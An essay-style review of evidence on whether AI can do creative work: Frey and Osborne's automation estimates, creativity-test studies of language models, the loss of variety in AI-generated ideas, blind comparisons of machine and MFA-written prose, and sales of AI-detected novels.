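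None of these replies addresses the argument from intention, which concerns how a work is made. A reader who is moved by an anonymous poem and then learns that a model produced it may feel that nobody was speaking to her, even though the words haven't changed. If enough readers react like that, how a work is made affects what people buy, and that is the main way the argument could protect a writer's income. Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* also raises the possibility that models might produce real art and their wide commercial use still harm human culture.

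### Frey and Osborne's study of 702 occupations

The idea that creative jobs were safe owed much of its authority to *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning specialist. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, but rated most artists, writers and scientists as low risk.

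They began with a simple model of production:

$$Q = (L_S + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_{NS}^{\,\beta}$$

$Q$ is output, $C$ is computer capital, $L_S$ is labour that computers can replace and $L_{NS}$ is labour that they cannot. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the irreplaceable labour matters. Because $C$ and $L_S$ are added together, a computer can simply stand in for a worker. $L_{NS}$ multiplies the rest, so cheaper computers make that kind of labour more productive. Frey and Osborne then specified what belongs in it:

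$$L_{NS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( L_{PM,i} + L_{C,i} + L_{SI,i} \right)$$

Frey and Osborne took three categories of tasks, which they called "engineering bottlenecks", from the technical literature and a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. These tasks need perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. Frey and Osborne therefore counted creative work as irreplaceable before examining any jobs.

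Frey and Osborne, drawing on Boden, argued that creative work would be hard to automate. Programs could already generate novelty. AARON, a drawing program, had made thousands of line drawings that galleries exhibited, and David Cope's EMI composed music in the styles of particular composers. The main obstacle was defining what people value clearly enough to program it, and those values differ between cultures and change over time. Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades unless engineers overcame this obstacle.

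The data came from O\*NET and covered 702 occupations with about 138 million workers. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to hand-label the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and otherwise 0. By a count of the published list, 37 occupations received a 1 and 33 received a 0.

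They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET scores that matched the bottlenecks. Two of these represented creative intelligence: "originality", the ability to come up with unusual or clever ideas or creative solutions, and "fine arts", knowledge of the theory and techniques of music, dance, visual art, drama and sculpture. The other seven included finger dexterity, negotiation and caring for people.

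Next they trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from scores. It gives each occupation a hidden number $f$ for how automatable it is, and converts this into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

An $f$ of zero gives 50%. They used a Gaussian process, which gives similar values of $f$ to occupations with similar scores. Its estimates move closer to 50% for occupations unlike any of the labelled ones. To check it, they trained it on half of the 70 labels, predicted the other half, and repeated this with a hundred random splits. The classifier correctly ranked a random pair of occupations, one labelled 1 and the other 0, about 89% of the time. They then trained it on all 70 and applied it to the full list.

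| Occupation | Label given by hand | Estimated probability of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | None | 1.5% |
| Fashion designers | 0 | 2.1% |
| Photographers | None | 2.1% |
| Writers and authors | None | 3.8% |
| Painters, sculptors and illustrators | None | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | None | 4.7% |
| Graphic designers | None | 8.2% |
| Actors | None | 37% |
| Interpreters and translators | None | 38% |
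| Technical writers | 1 | 89% |
| Models | None | 98% |

In the official category for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, only fashion designers, athletes and technical writers had labels. The 3.8% for novelists and other authors was therefore inferred by comparing their nine scores with those of lawyers, physicists, cashiers and other labelled workers, without using any evidence from machines' attempts to write stories.

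Low-risk occupations average 51 for originality and high-risk ones 32, and for fine arts the averages are 12 and 1.3. These differences can't confirm that creativity protects jobs, because the researchers chose these scores believing that creative work was hard to automate, and they held the same belief when they assigned the labels. The classifier might have found no link between originality and the labels, so the check does show that their judgements were consistent. But a group that was equally consistent and wrong about creative work would have got the same 89%.

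Frey and Osborne treated their labels as fallible, and the classifier's estimates sometimes differed from them. Waiters, labelled 0, received 94%, and surveyors, labelled 1, received 38%. The estimates also sometimes conflicted with the paper's text, which uses actors as an example of workers whose tasks are unlikely to be automated soon. Actors received 37%, which is in the paper's medium-risk group, starting at 30%.

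Headline numbers rarely come with such qualifications. Fortune (2015) reported on a follow-up study for Nesta, a British non-profit. The study classed 21% of US employment as highly creative and put 86% of those workers at low or no risk of automation. The 86% figure rested on an assumption about engineering, but it was presented as a statistic about workers' prospects.

### The revision after generative AI

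Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated the technology. They concede that machines can now do creative tasks that centre on recombining existing ideas. They had earlier argued that a computer would need a large store of human knowledge and a way to benchmark its attempts before it could make a subtle joke. Language models have both, they write, because developers train them on vast amounts of text and then reinforce the answers people prefer.

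"The Future of Employment" (2013) argued that creative work would be hard to automate because programmers would first have to state creative values clearly enough to encode them. Engineers writing rules by hand never managed this, but training on raters' preferences offered a way around it. It is less clear how well those preferences reflect creative value, particularly for work that offends current taste.

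Frey and Osborne moved the boundary between machine and human creative work to conceptual leaps. They suggested that a model might write another Batman plot but not Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs". In Boden's terms, they now expected machines to manage much of combinational creativity, but still expected transformational creativity to stay human.

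They give three reasons for the new boundary. Models lack experience of the physical world, whereas Duchamp had seen urinals before he presented one as art. In a crowdsourcing experiment, AI's solutions had potentially high financial value but were generally less novel than people's. A developer can have a system optimise for the score in a game, but can't say what it should optimise for when the goal is something entirely new.

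The experiment tested models from 2023, and its results may not hold for later ones. The argument about optimising would also rule out Duchamp's *Fountain*, since he had no formula for it either. He only needed to recognise a promising idea when he had one, and human judges might be able to do that for a machine that produced many candidates. *Fountain* is also a poor example for their case because it could be described as an unfamiliar combination of two familiar things, a plumbing fixture and an art exhibition, and they say generative AI is good at such combinations.

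They were less reassuring about pay than in 2013. They compared language models with the satellite navigation that let newcomers compete with experienced taxi drivers. When Uber entered a US city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%. They expected average writers and designers using AI to undercut more skilled competitors in the same way. The stars would be safer, they thought, because models trained on huge amounts of ordinary text tend towards average human performance. They still expected the bottlenecks they identified in 2013 to hold unless there were major breakthroughs. They also suggested, wrongly as it turned out, that such models might not get much better than those of the day.

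### Altman on poetry

On 17 October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how good the then unreleased GPT-6 would be at poetry (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Cowen guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model that could match Pablo Neruda's median poem but not his best. Altman expected a model to write what Cowen would call "a real poet's okay poem", but he wouldn't say whether it would be GPT-6 or GPT-7.

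Altman was describing a stage in the models' improvement, though by itself the remark sounds like an admission that even the next models would be middling poets. Cowen then said that models would get to 8.8 out of 10 within a few years but might never write a 10, and Altman answered, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care." He thinks people value great art partly because a person made it, and compared this with chess, where players still want to beat one another although machines are far better than any of them. So Altman rejects the claim that machines can't produce great creative work, but accepts that people will still want work made by humans.

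Cowen doubted that training would get a model to a 10. Developers judge poems against rubrics, and the greatest poems may be great in ways that no rubric includes, so training on rubrics could even make a model less likely to write one. Altman replied that people who can't write a 10 may still be able to recognise one, which might be enough of a training signal. Cowen suspected that humanity works out which poems are great only collectively and over a long time. If he is right, developers have that signal for old poems but would have to wait decades to get it for new ones.

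Altman offered no test results to support his forecast, and he sells the product it concerns. His comparison with chess also fits some kinds of creative work better than others. A chess audience comes to watch two people compete, and a reader of Neruda may also care about the person behind the work. But a company that uses background music in a training video probably doesn't know the composer's name.

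## How do language models score on psychologists' tests of creativity?

Psychologists have creativity tests that take minutes, whereas judging whether a poem is great can take decades. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied answers to an open-ended question. Researchers have compared language models with people on them many times, with conflicting results.

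### The tests and their scoring

In the Alternate Uses Task, introduced by the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, test-takers list unusual uses for a common object such as a brick. Building a house is an ordinary answer, and using it as a paperweight is a slightly better one. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, list four qualities that researchers look for. Fluency is the number of distinct answers, originality is how far they are from obvious ones, flexibility is the number of categories they span, and elaboration is their level of detail. Someone who lists ten kinds of building scores well on fluency but poorly on flexibility.

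The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are a longer set of exercises, marked by human raters. People imagine the consequences of an improbable event in some exercises and complete an unfinished drawing in others. In an early study, GPT-4 scored in the top 1% for originality and fluency, though a machine can easily do well on fluency because it can keep producing ideas without tiring.

The Divergent Association Task, published in 2021, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program does the scoring. It represents each word by a vector, a long list of numbers worked out from the words that tend to appear near it in a huge collection of text. Words with similar uses have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the words are. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at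 right angles. The score is the mean distance between the words, times 100:

$$\text{DAT} = 100 \times \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words and $v_i$ is the vector of word $i$. The original procedure uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs.

Suppose someone lists only "cat", "dog" and "treaty", and the cosines (invented for this example) are 0.8 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.1 for the other two pairs. The distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.67, so the score is 67. If the person replaces "dog" with "gravel", which has a cosine of 0.2 with "cat" and 0.1 with "treaty", the distances become 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 and the score rises to 87.

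### The study of 100,000 people

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, gave this task to models released between January 2023 and June 2025 and collected 500 lists from each. They compared the scores with those of 100,000 English speakers, balanced for age and sex. Several models scored higher than the average person, but none reached the mean of the more creative half of the sample.

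If human scores follow a bell curve, the mean of the upper half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore three in four people and still fall below that mean. GPT-4's best average in the temperature experiment, 85.6, was higher than 72% of the human scores. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) had placed GPT-4 above 96% of people on the same task, so the percentile depends a good deal on the people and settings that researchers choose.

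One of those settings is temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next word. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 scored higher and repeated itself less from one list to the next. In the main comparison, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant", while more than 90% of the lists from its successor GPT-4-turbo contained "ocean". The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists. Repetition across lists doesn't affect the score, because the task's formula only measures the distance between words within a list.

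Scores also depended on the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored higher when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told them to vary the words' etymology, and lower when told to use opposites, since opposites such as "light" and "darkness" are quite close in meaning. Newer versions did not reliably score higher, and GPT-4-turbo scored clearly below GPT-4.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also had three of the models write haiku, film synopses and flash fiction (very short stories). They scored the texts by Divergent Semantic Integration, which measures how far apart in meaning a text's words are, using vectors that take the surrounding sentence into account. Human haiku and synopses scored higher than the models'. They compared only the models on flash fiction, and GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5. Raising the temperature increased GPT-4's scores for synopses and flash fiction but not for haiku.

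On a different measure, based on how little a text repeats itself, people again scored higher for haiku, but the models scored higher for synopses. The human authors were probably more skilled writers than the general public who took the word test. Their haiku also strayed further from nature, the form's traditional subject, so part of their lead may come from ignoring that convention. Neither measure accounts for whether anyone would enjoy reading the texts.

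Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude from these results that fears of AI replacing creative professionals are premature. Lists of ten nouns are weak evidence for that, especially since newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

### Scores for models from 2026

In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the word task 700 times to each of 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. They compared the models with 26,585 people from 159 countries and regions, who averaged 80.9.

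They show the models' scores only on a graph, but the average for each family can be calculated from their regression. Kimi 2.6, the only model in its family, averaged about 83.5. The two Claude models averaged about 78.8, OpenAI's five (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4) about 76.8, and the two versions of DeepSeek V4 about 75.4. Most of these recent systems therefore did no better than an average person. The human average varies between studies, however. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) report a mean of 76.95 for their 151 American adults, which the Claude models would have beaten.

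Larger models did better up to a point. Zhuo and colleagues describe the pattern as diminishing returns, but the curve they fitted peaks at a little under 100 billion parameters and then falls. I would not read much into the fall, because a quadratic curve has to turn somewhere and the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates.

In the writing task, the models summarised the plots of 250 real films. Scored the same way, summaries by OpenAI's models averaged about 73 and those by Kimi and DeepSeek about 74, compared with 72.6 for summaries by people. This reverses the earlier result for synopses, but the models may have read about these films in training.

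### The meta-analysis

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Across 100 comparisons between models and people working alone, $g$ was −0.05, a negligible and statistically insignificant difference in people's favour.

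The results behind this near-tie vary so much that a new comparison could plausibly favour either models or humans by two standard deviations. The models did much better than humans on the Alternate Uses Task ($g$ = 0.86) but much worse in creative writing ($g$ = −0.72). They also outscored laypeople ($g$ = 0.92) but did slightly worse than participants from universities. The overall near-tie is therefore a poor guide to how models will perform on any particular task.

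The average is also less secure than the number of studies (28) suggests, because *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* supplied 52 of the 100 comparisons. Holzner and colleagues found that removing any single comparison made little difference, but removing all 52 would be a much stronger test. They also found signs that some results favourable to the models were missing from the literature, and correcting for this moved $g$ to 0.36, a modest advantage for the models. Most of the evidence concerns old models, since the search for studies ended in May 2025.

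Holzner and colleagues also found that people using AI produced somewhat more creative ideas than people working alone ($g$ = 0.27). Laypeople gained most, while academics and business professionals showed no clear benefit. But the ideas produced with AI were much less diverse ($g$ = −0.86). This figure comes from only six comparisons in four studies. Without the most extreme comparison, it shrinks to −0.66 but stays clearly negative.

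### How good ideas become alike

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of a set of works or ideas, and it can happen even while every item in the set improves. Suppose five students each propose a product, and customers rate the proposals out of 10.

| | Working alone | Using the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Products | Five different ones | Four desk organisers, one bottle strap |
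| Average rating | 5.2 | 7 |
| Best rating | 8 | 7 |
| Pairs of students with different products | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Four of the five students are better off with the model, so they have good reason to use it. But a company that wants one outstanding product is worse off, because its best option has fallen from 8 to 7 and it has only two products to choose from.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured both effects using product ideas. They took 200 ideas that MBA students had proposed in 2021 for products aimed at college students and costing $50 or less. GPT-4 produced another 200, half of them after seeing examples of successful ideas. About 20 college-age people rated how likely they were to buy each product.

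The students' ideas averaged 40.4% on this scale, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without examples and 49.3% with them. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 best ideas. More persuasive writing doesn't seem to explain the gap, because rewriting the students' proposals in GPT-4's style made no significant difference to their ratings. Other raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students', at about 36% against 41%.

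Variety fell much further. Terwiesch and colleagues turned each idea into a vector and averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs, so a higher score means more similar ideas. The students' ideas scored 0.22, while GPT-4's scored 0.41 without examples and 0.43 with them. At least 80% of the gap remained after the researchers had a model rewrite all the ideas, so the gap came mostly from the substance of the ideas. They found the same loss of variety in data from three earlier studies.

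The lack of variety may not have mattered much in this case. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy it. But survey respondents can undervalue unfamiliar products, and a set of similar ideas is a bigger problem for a company that doesn't yet know what its customers want.

### Attempts to restore variety

Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways to increase diversity, mostly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher number means more diversity.

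| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting ideas, then revising them for variety | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
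| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making ideas "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o giving one idea in each separate session | 0.452 |

Pooling the four companies' models raised diversity close to the students' level, leaving no statistically significant difference. Random personas worked nearly as well. Sonnets barely helped, presumably because they have little to do with products. Asking for bolder ideas reduced diversity because GPT-4o kept adding scents.

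The lowest score in the table probably best reflects everyday use, in which thousands of people make similar requests to a chatbot in separate conversations. A model that writes a hundred ideas in one session can use its earlier suggestions to avoid repeating itself, but it has no record of what it suggested in other sessions. Techniques that give one careful manager more varied ideas may therefore do little when many people each ask once.

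GPT-4o also matched the students' ideas more closely when it generated more of its own. The average distance from a student's idea to the nearest machine idea fell from 0.546 with 100 machine ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. The hardest student idea to match was still far from the nearest machine idea, at 0.711.

Most later models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, produced the least varied ideas of any model tested and repeatedly suggested desk organisers. Terwiesch and colleagues note that Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, found no significant improvement on the Divergent Association Task over two years of models. The product study includes no models from after early 2025, so its results may not hold for current ones.

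### Do the scores predict real creative work?

*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes divergent thinking as a reliable indicator of real-world achievement, whereas Huang and colleagues consider laboratory tasks far removed from such achievement. In people, the correlation is weak, at around 0.2 in meta-analyses, so test scores account for only about 4% of the differences in achievement.

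Even the weak link between test scores and creative work may not hold for a model. A person who lists ten unrelated nouns must search their memory and resist obvious associations, and the same skill may help them write a story or design an experiment. A model may have read papers about the test, including sample answers and the scoring rule, so it could score well without that skill. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how much of this material was in the training data, and they treat the models' large advantages as upper estimates.

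Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that most model families scored higher when the prompt named the test and asked for a maximum score. More damagingly, no model family at any temperature outscored a program that picked nouns from a dictionary at random, when they scored the lists with a newer kind of word vector that makes scores harder to inflate with rare words. Although people find it hard to get a high score, a program can do it by choosing words at random, so a high score alone isn't evidence of creativity in a machine.

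Semantic distance measures how novel an idea is, but not how useful. In word-association data analysed in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, it correlated almost perfectly with people's ratings of novelty but only moderately with their ratings of creativity.

Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed a version in which the ten words must differ from each other but still relate to a cue. Given "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition", among others. Random nouns fail this test because they have nothing to do with the cue. Smaller models often did best, while more advanced families produced words that were closer to the cue and less novel. Nakajima and colleagues suspect post-training is partly responsible.

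Models' general intelligence scores were also a poor predictor of their results on Huang and colleagues' LiveIdeaBench, which asks more than 40 models for scientific ideas based on a single keyword. QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small model, matched leading systems that scored far higher on general tests. However, other language models judged the responses, and nobody ran the experiments to check whether the ideas were right.

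## How good is machine-written fiction and poetry?

Asking people to compare finished texts tests the quality of a model's poems and stories more directly than creativity tests, which score its lists and ideas. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery did this with poetry in 2024 and put the result in their paper's title, "AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably". *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites the study, which is now mainly of historical interest because much newer models have replaced those of 2024. The higher average rating also doesn't show that a model can write the great poems Cowen and Altman were discussing, since readers may prefer a clear, pleasant poem to a difficult one on first reading.

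Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested literary prose in much more detail in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance so that they could not choose them later to suit the results.

### Fifty authors to imitate

Chakrabarty and colleagues picked 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Kazuo Ishiguro, and recruited 28 writers to compete with language models at imitating those authors. Nearly all the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the usual advanced degree in creative writing in the United States. Several have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers.

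The writers and the models received the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages by an author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage from the author's work. They had to write that passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human passages. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

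The researchers produced the machine passages in two ways. For the prompting condition, they gave the brief to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of 2024, and collected 50 passages from each. For the fine-tuning condition, they bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the original text. They excluded the passage that the writers had to imitate from the training data. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions, making 90 pairs.

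Two groups of readers judged the pairs without knowing who or what had written each passage: the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from the US and UK, recruited online. To judge quality, readers chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it. Altogether they made 10,920 choices.

### From odds ratios to percentages

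Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where a number above 1 favours the machine. For the trained readers' judgements of quality, the ratio was 0.13 with prompting and 1.87 after fine-tuning. These numbers are easy to misread. If a reader chooses the machine's passage with probability $p$, the odds of that choice are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds of choosing the human passage are $(1-p)/p$. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

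$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2}, \qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

Trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage 58% of the time, which matches the probability that Chakrabarty and colleagues give. This figure comes from the odds ratio of 1.87, whose square root is 1.37, and 1.37 divided by 2.37 is 0.58. Treating 1.87 as ordinary odds would give 65%. The same formula converts the odds ratio of 0.13 for prompting alone to 27%, so trained readers chose the human passage about 73% of the time in that case. That is a lead of nearly three to one, much less than the "six- to eight-fold preferences" the paper describes.

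| Readers | Machine text | Odds ratio, quality | Chose the machine for quality | Odds ratio, style | Chose the machine for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

Trained readers clearly preferred the fine-tuned passages for style, but only modestly for quality. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% is about 52% to 63%, and the fine-tuned condition had only 30 machine passages. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers chose the machine's passage more than half the time on quality, and for 21 authors the lead was statistically significant. But general readers made 21 of every 24 of these judgements, so the counts mostly reflect their taste.

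General readers as a group leaned towards the machine, but they agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.08 on the quality of the prompted passages and 0.12 on the fine-tuned ones. The trained readers scored 0.41 and 0.67.

### What fine-tuning changed

When only prompted, the models wrote prose with features that trained readers disliked, such as frequent clichés. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Among prompted passages, trained readers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like, while general readers were no less likely to choose them.

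Cliché density accounted for only 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices when models were prompted, and for a statistically insignificant 1.3% after fine-tuning. Together, the three textual features that Chakrabarty and colleagues examined accounted for about a quarter of the link with prompting. Most of what trained readers disliked about the prompted passages is therefore still unidentified.

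A fine-tuned model imitating the American novelist Marilynne Robinson wrote "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking" and continued with several more clauses of the same form. One of the expert readers praised the rhythm of this repetition and thought the human version was less successful at establishing one. Fine-tuning removed much of the blandness that Chiang complained of, but it did so through imitation, so his complaint about derivative work still applies.

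The amount of text an author had published had little effect on how well the fine-tuned model did. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have earned $25,000 for that many words at the study's rates. But the $81 covers only raw text. A book of 100,000 words would take more than 220 passages of the length tested, and someone would still have to plan it, choose the passages, join them and edit the result.

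### One experiment in two papers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the machine's in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs. The two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, rather than an experiment and its replication. Both have 28 writers, 50 authors, 150 prompted pairs and 90 fine-tuned pairs, and both used the same three models under the same ethics approval number. Their figures for agreement among the expert readers also match. The panels of general readers differ in size, with 131 people in the 2026 paper and 516 in the other, so that part may include separate data.

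The percentages differ because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, and majority voting enlarges a lead. If three readers each choose the human passage independently with probability 0.73, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time. Likewise, a 58% preference for the machine becomes about 62%. Both sets of percentages come from the same preferences, so they should count only once as evidence.

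The 2026 paper also reports the readers' reasons. General readers tended to praise passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and paid more attention to imagery, point of view and what a passage left unsaid. Two experts who judged the same pair of Annie Ernaux imitations both marked one down for explaining too much.

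Chakrabarty and Dhillon then interviewed 21 of the writers. Each first received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, a judge had preferred the machine's passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the machine's passage to a colleague's. Several were distressed. One had "never thought a machine would be capable of style", and another had gone back to his own work to look for something a model could not mimic. A third worried about having rewarded readability over anything new. Some now placed the value of writing in the process and the experience behind it, which is a claim about how people create rather than about what they produce. Because the writers saw only pairs that the machine had won, their reactions are evidence of how writers respond to losing, not of what they think of machine prose in general.

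### Short passages and borrowed styles

The experiment compared the models with talented early-career writers, who were paid $75 a passage to imitate authors such as Atwood and Ishiguro. One of these writers later described the task as paid work done under time constraints. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the imitated authors' original passages out of the quality comparison because judges might recognise them or find them online. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether readers would prefer a fine-tuned model to the author it imitates.

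The brief also supplied the characters, the events and often the order in which they happened, so readers were mainly judging how well the passage handled sentences, voice and detail. No one had to build a plot or show a character changing over 300 pages. Every passage was also meant to copy an existing style, and developing a new one is a large part of what made these authors famous.

The models are also old. A current model might do much better than 27% with trained readers from prompting alone, so that figure is not a reliable measure of machine prose in late 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz that The New York Times published in March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred machine passages to human ones. This supports the finding that general readers lean slightly towards machine prose, but people who choose to take a newspaper quiz are not a random sample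 of readers.

### Whole stories by newer models

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied complete stories averaging 4,753 words. They took 10,272 human stories from published anthologies, had a model infer a writing prompt from each one, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the five, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how openly the story states its theme and how often it jumps in time. Human checkers largely agreed with a sample of these answers.

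Russell and colleagues used the answers to train a classifier to tell human stories from machine ones. They left out all questions about style, so the classifier could use only features such as plot, character and structure. It still achieved a macro-F1 score of 93.2% on new stories. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then gives the human and machine classes equal weight. When the researchers edited the machine stories to change their style, the score stayed about the same, at 93.9%.

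The models tended to spell out their themes and keep to one tidy plot, which the protagonist's choice resolved. Human writers made their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous, moved around in time more and used late revelations that changed the meaning of earlier scenes. The models also differed from each other. Events in Claude's stories escalated very little, and GPT often used gossip to advance the plot.

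These differences don't measure quality, and many readers like a tidy plot. The comparison also favored the human stories, which editors had already selected for publication. But expert readers in the imitation experiment had penalized over-explaining, and Russell and colleagues found it in models released more than a year after GPT-4o. The imitation experiment could not have revealed weak plots, because the summaries fixed the events in advance. Fine-tuning on an author's sentences may therefore remove the most obvious signs of machine writing but leave the deeper ones.

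Human ratings of long machine-written stories don't always include human-written stories for comparison. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares three methods of generating long stories. Human readers gave the best one, NarraWorld, 84.5 out of 100 and the lowest-scoring one 80.1. All 15 stories were machine-written, so the scores don't show how close the best was to a good human writer. The results also show a problem with replacing readers with an AI judge, which scored the stories 5.71 points higher on average than people did. Its scores correlated only weakly with theirs on style and creativity, at 0.38, although the human readers also differed from one another there by nine points on average.

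*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) used a longer reading test, in which 15 keen readers compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word passages (about 30 pages) from Japanese, Polish and French novels. They preferred the human translations, even though they could not reliably identify the machine's. The panel was small, and a translator doesn't have to invent a story, but the result is a reason to doubt that a preference measured on 450 words would hold for a whole book.

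### Novels on sale

Sales provide evidence about the quality of full-length books, though they also depend on price, covers and advertising. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon, mostly romance, fantasy, crime and science fiction. In 20% of the books, the detector classed more than a quarter of the text as machine-written. None of the books came with a disclosure about whether it contained machine-written text.

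The books with this much detected AI text sold worse than average, making 12.1% of early sales and filling 10% of the places in the top-selling 5%. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that books flagged from their previews received lower ratings and sold less. Yet the most successful novel with this much detected AI text brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales, so at least some such novels satisfy enough buyers to succeed commercially.

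A large sales total can come from many books that each sell poorly. An author using the name Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of fewer than 250 per book.

Detector errors affect all the figures for detected text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. Since Pangram detected only 3% of the fine-tuned passages in the imitation experiment, these counts could miss the machine prose that readers like most. But a book just above the 25% threshold could be mostly human-written.

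### Disputed prizes and cancelled books

A major prize for a story that its author had openly generated would be strong evidence that machine fiction can satisfy expert judges. The best-known disputes of 2026 don't provide it, because the accused writers deny the claims and the evidence is mixed.

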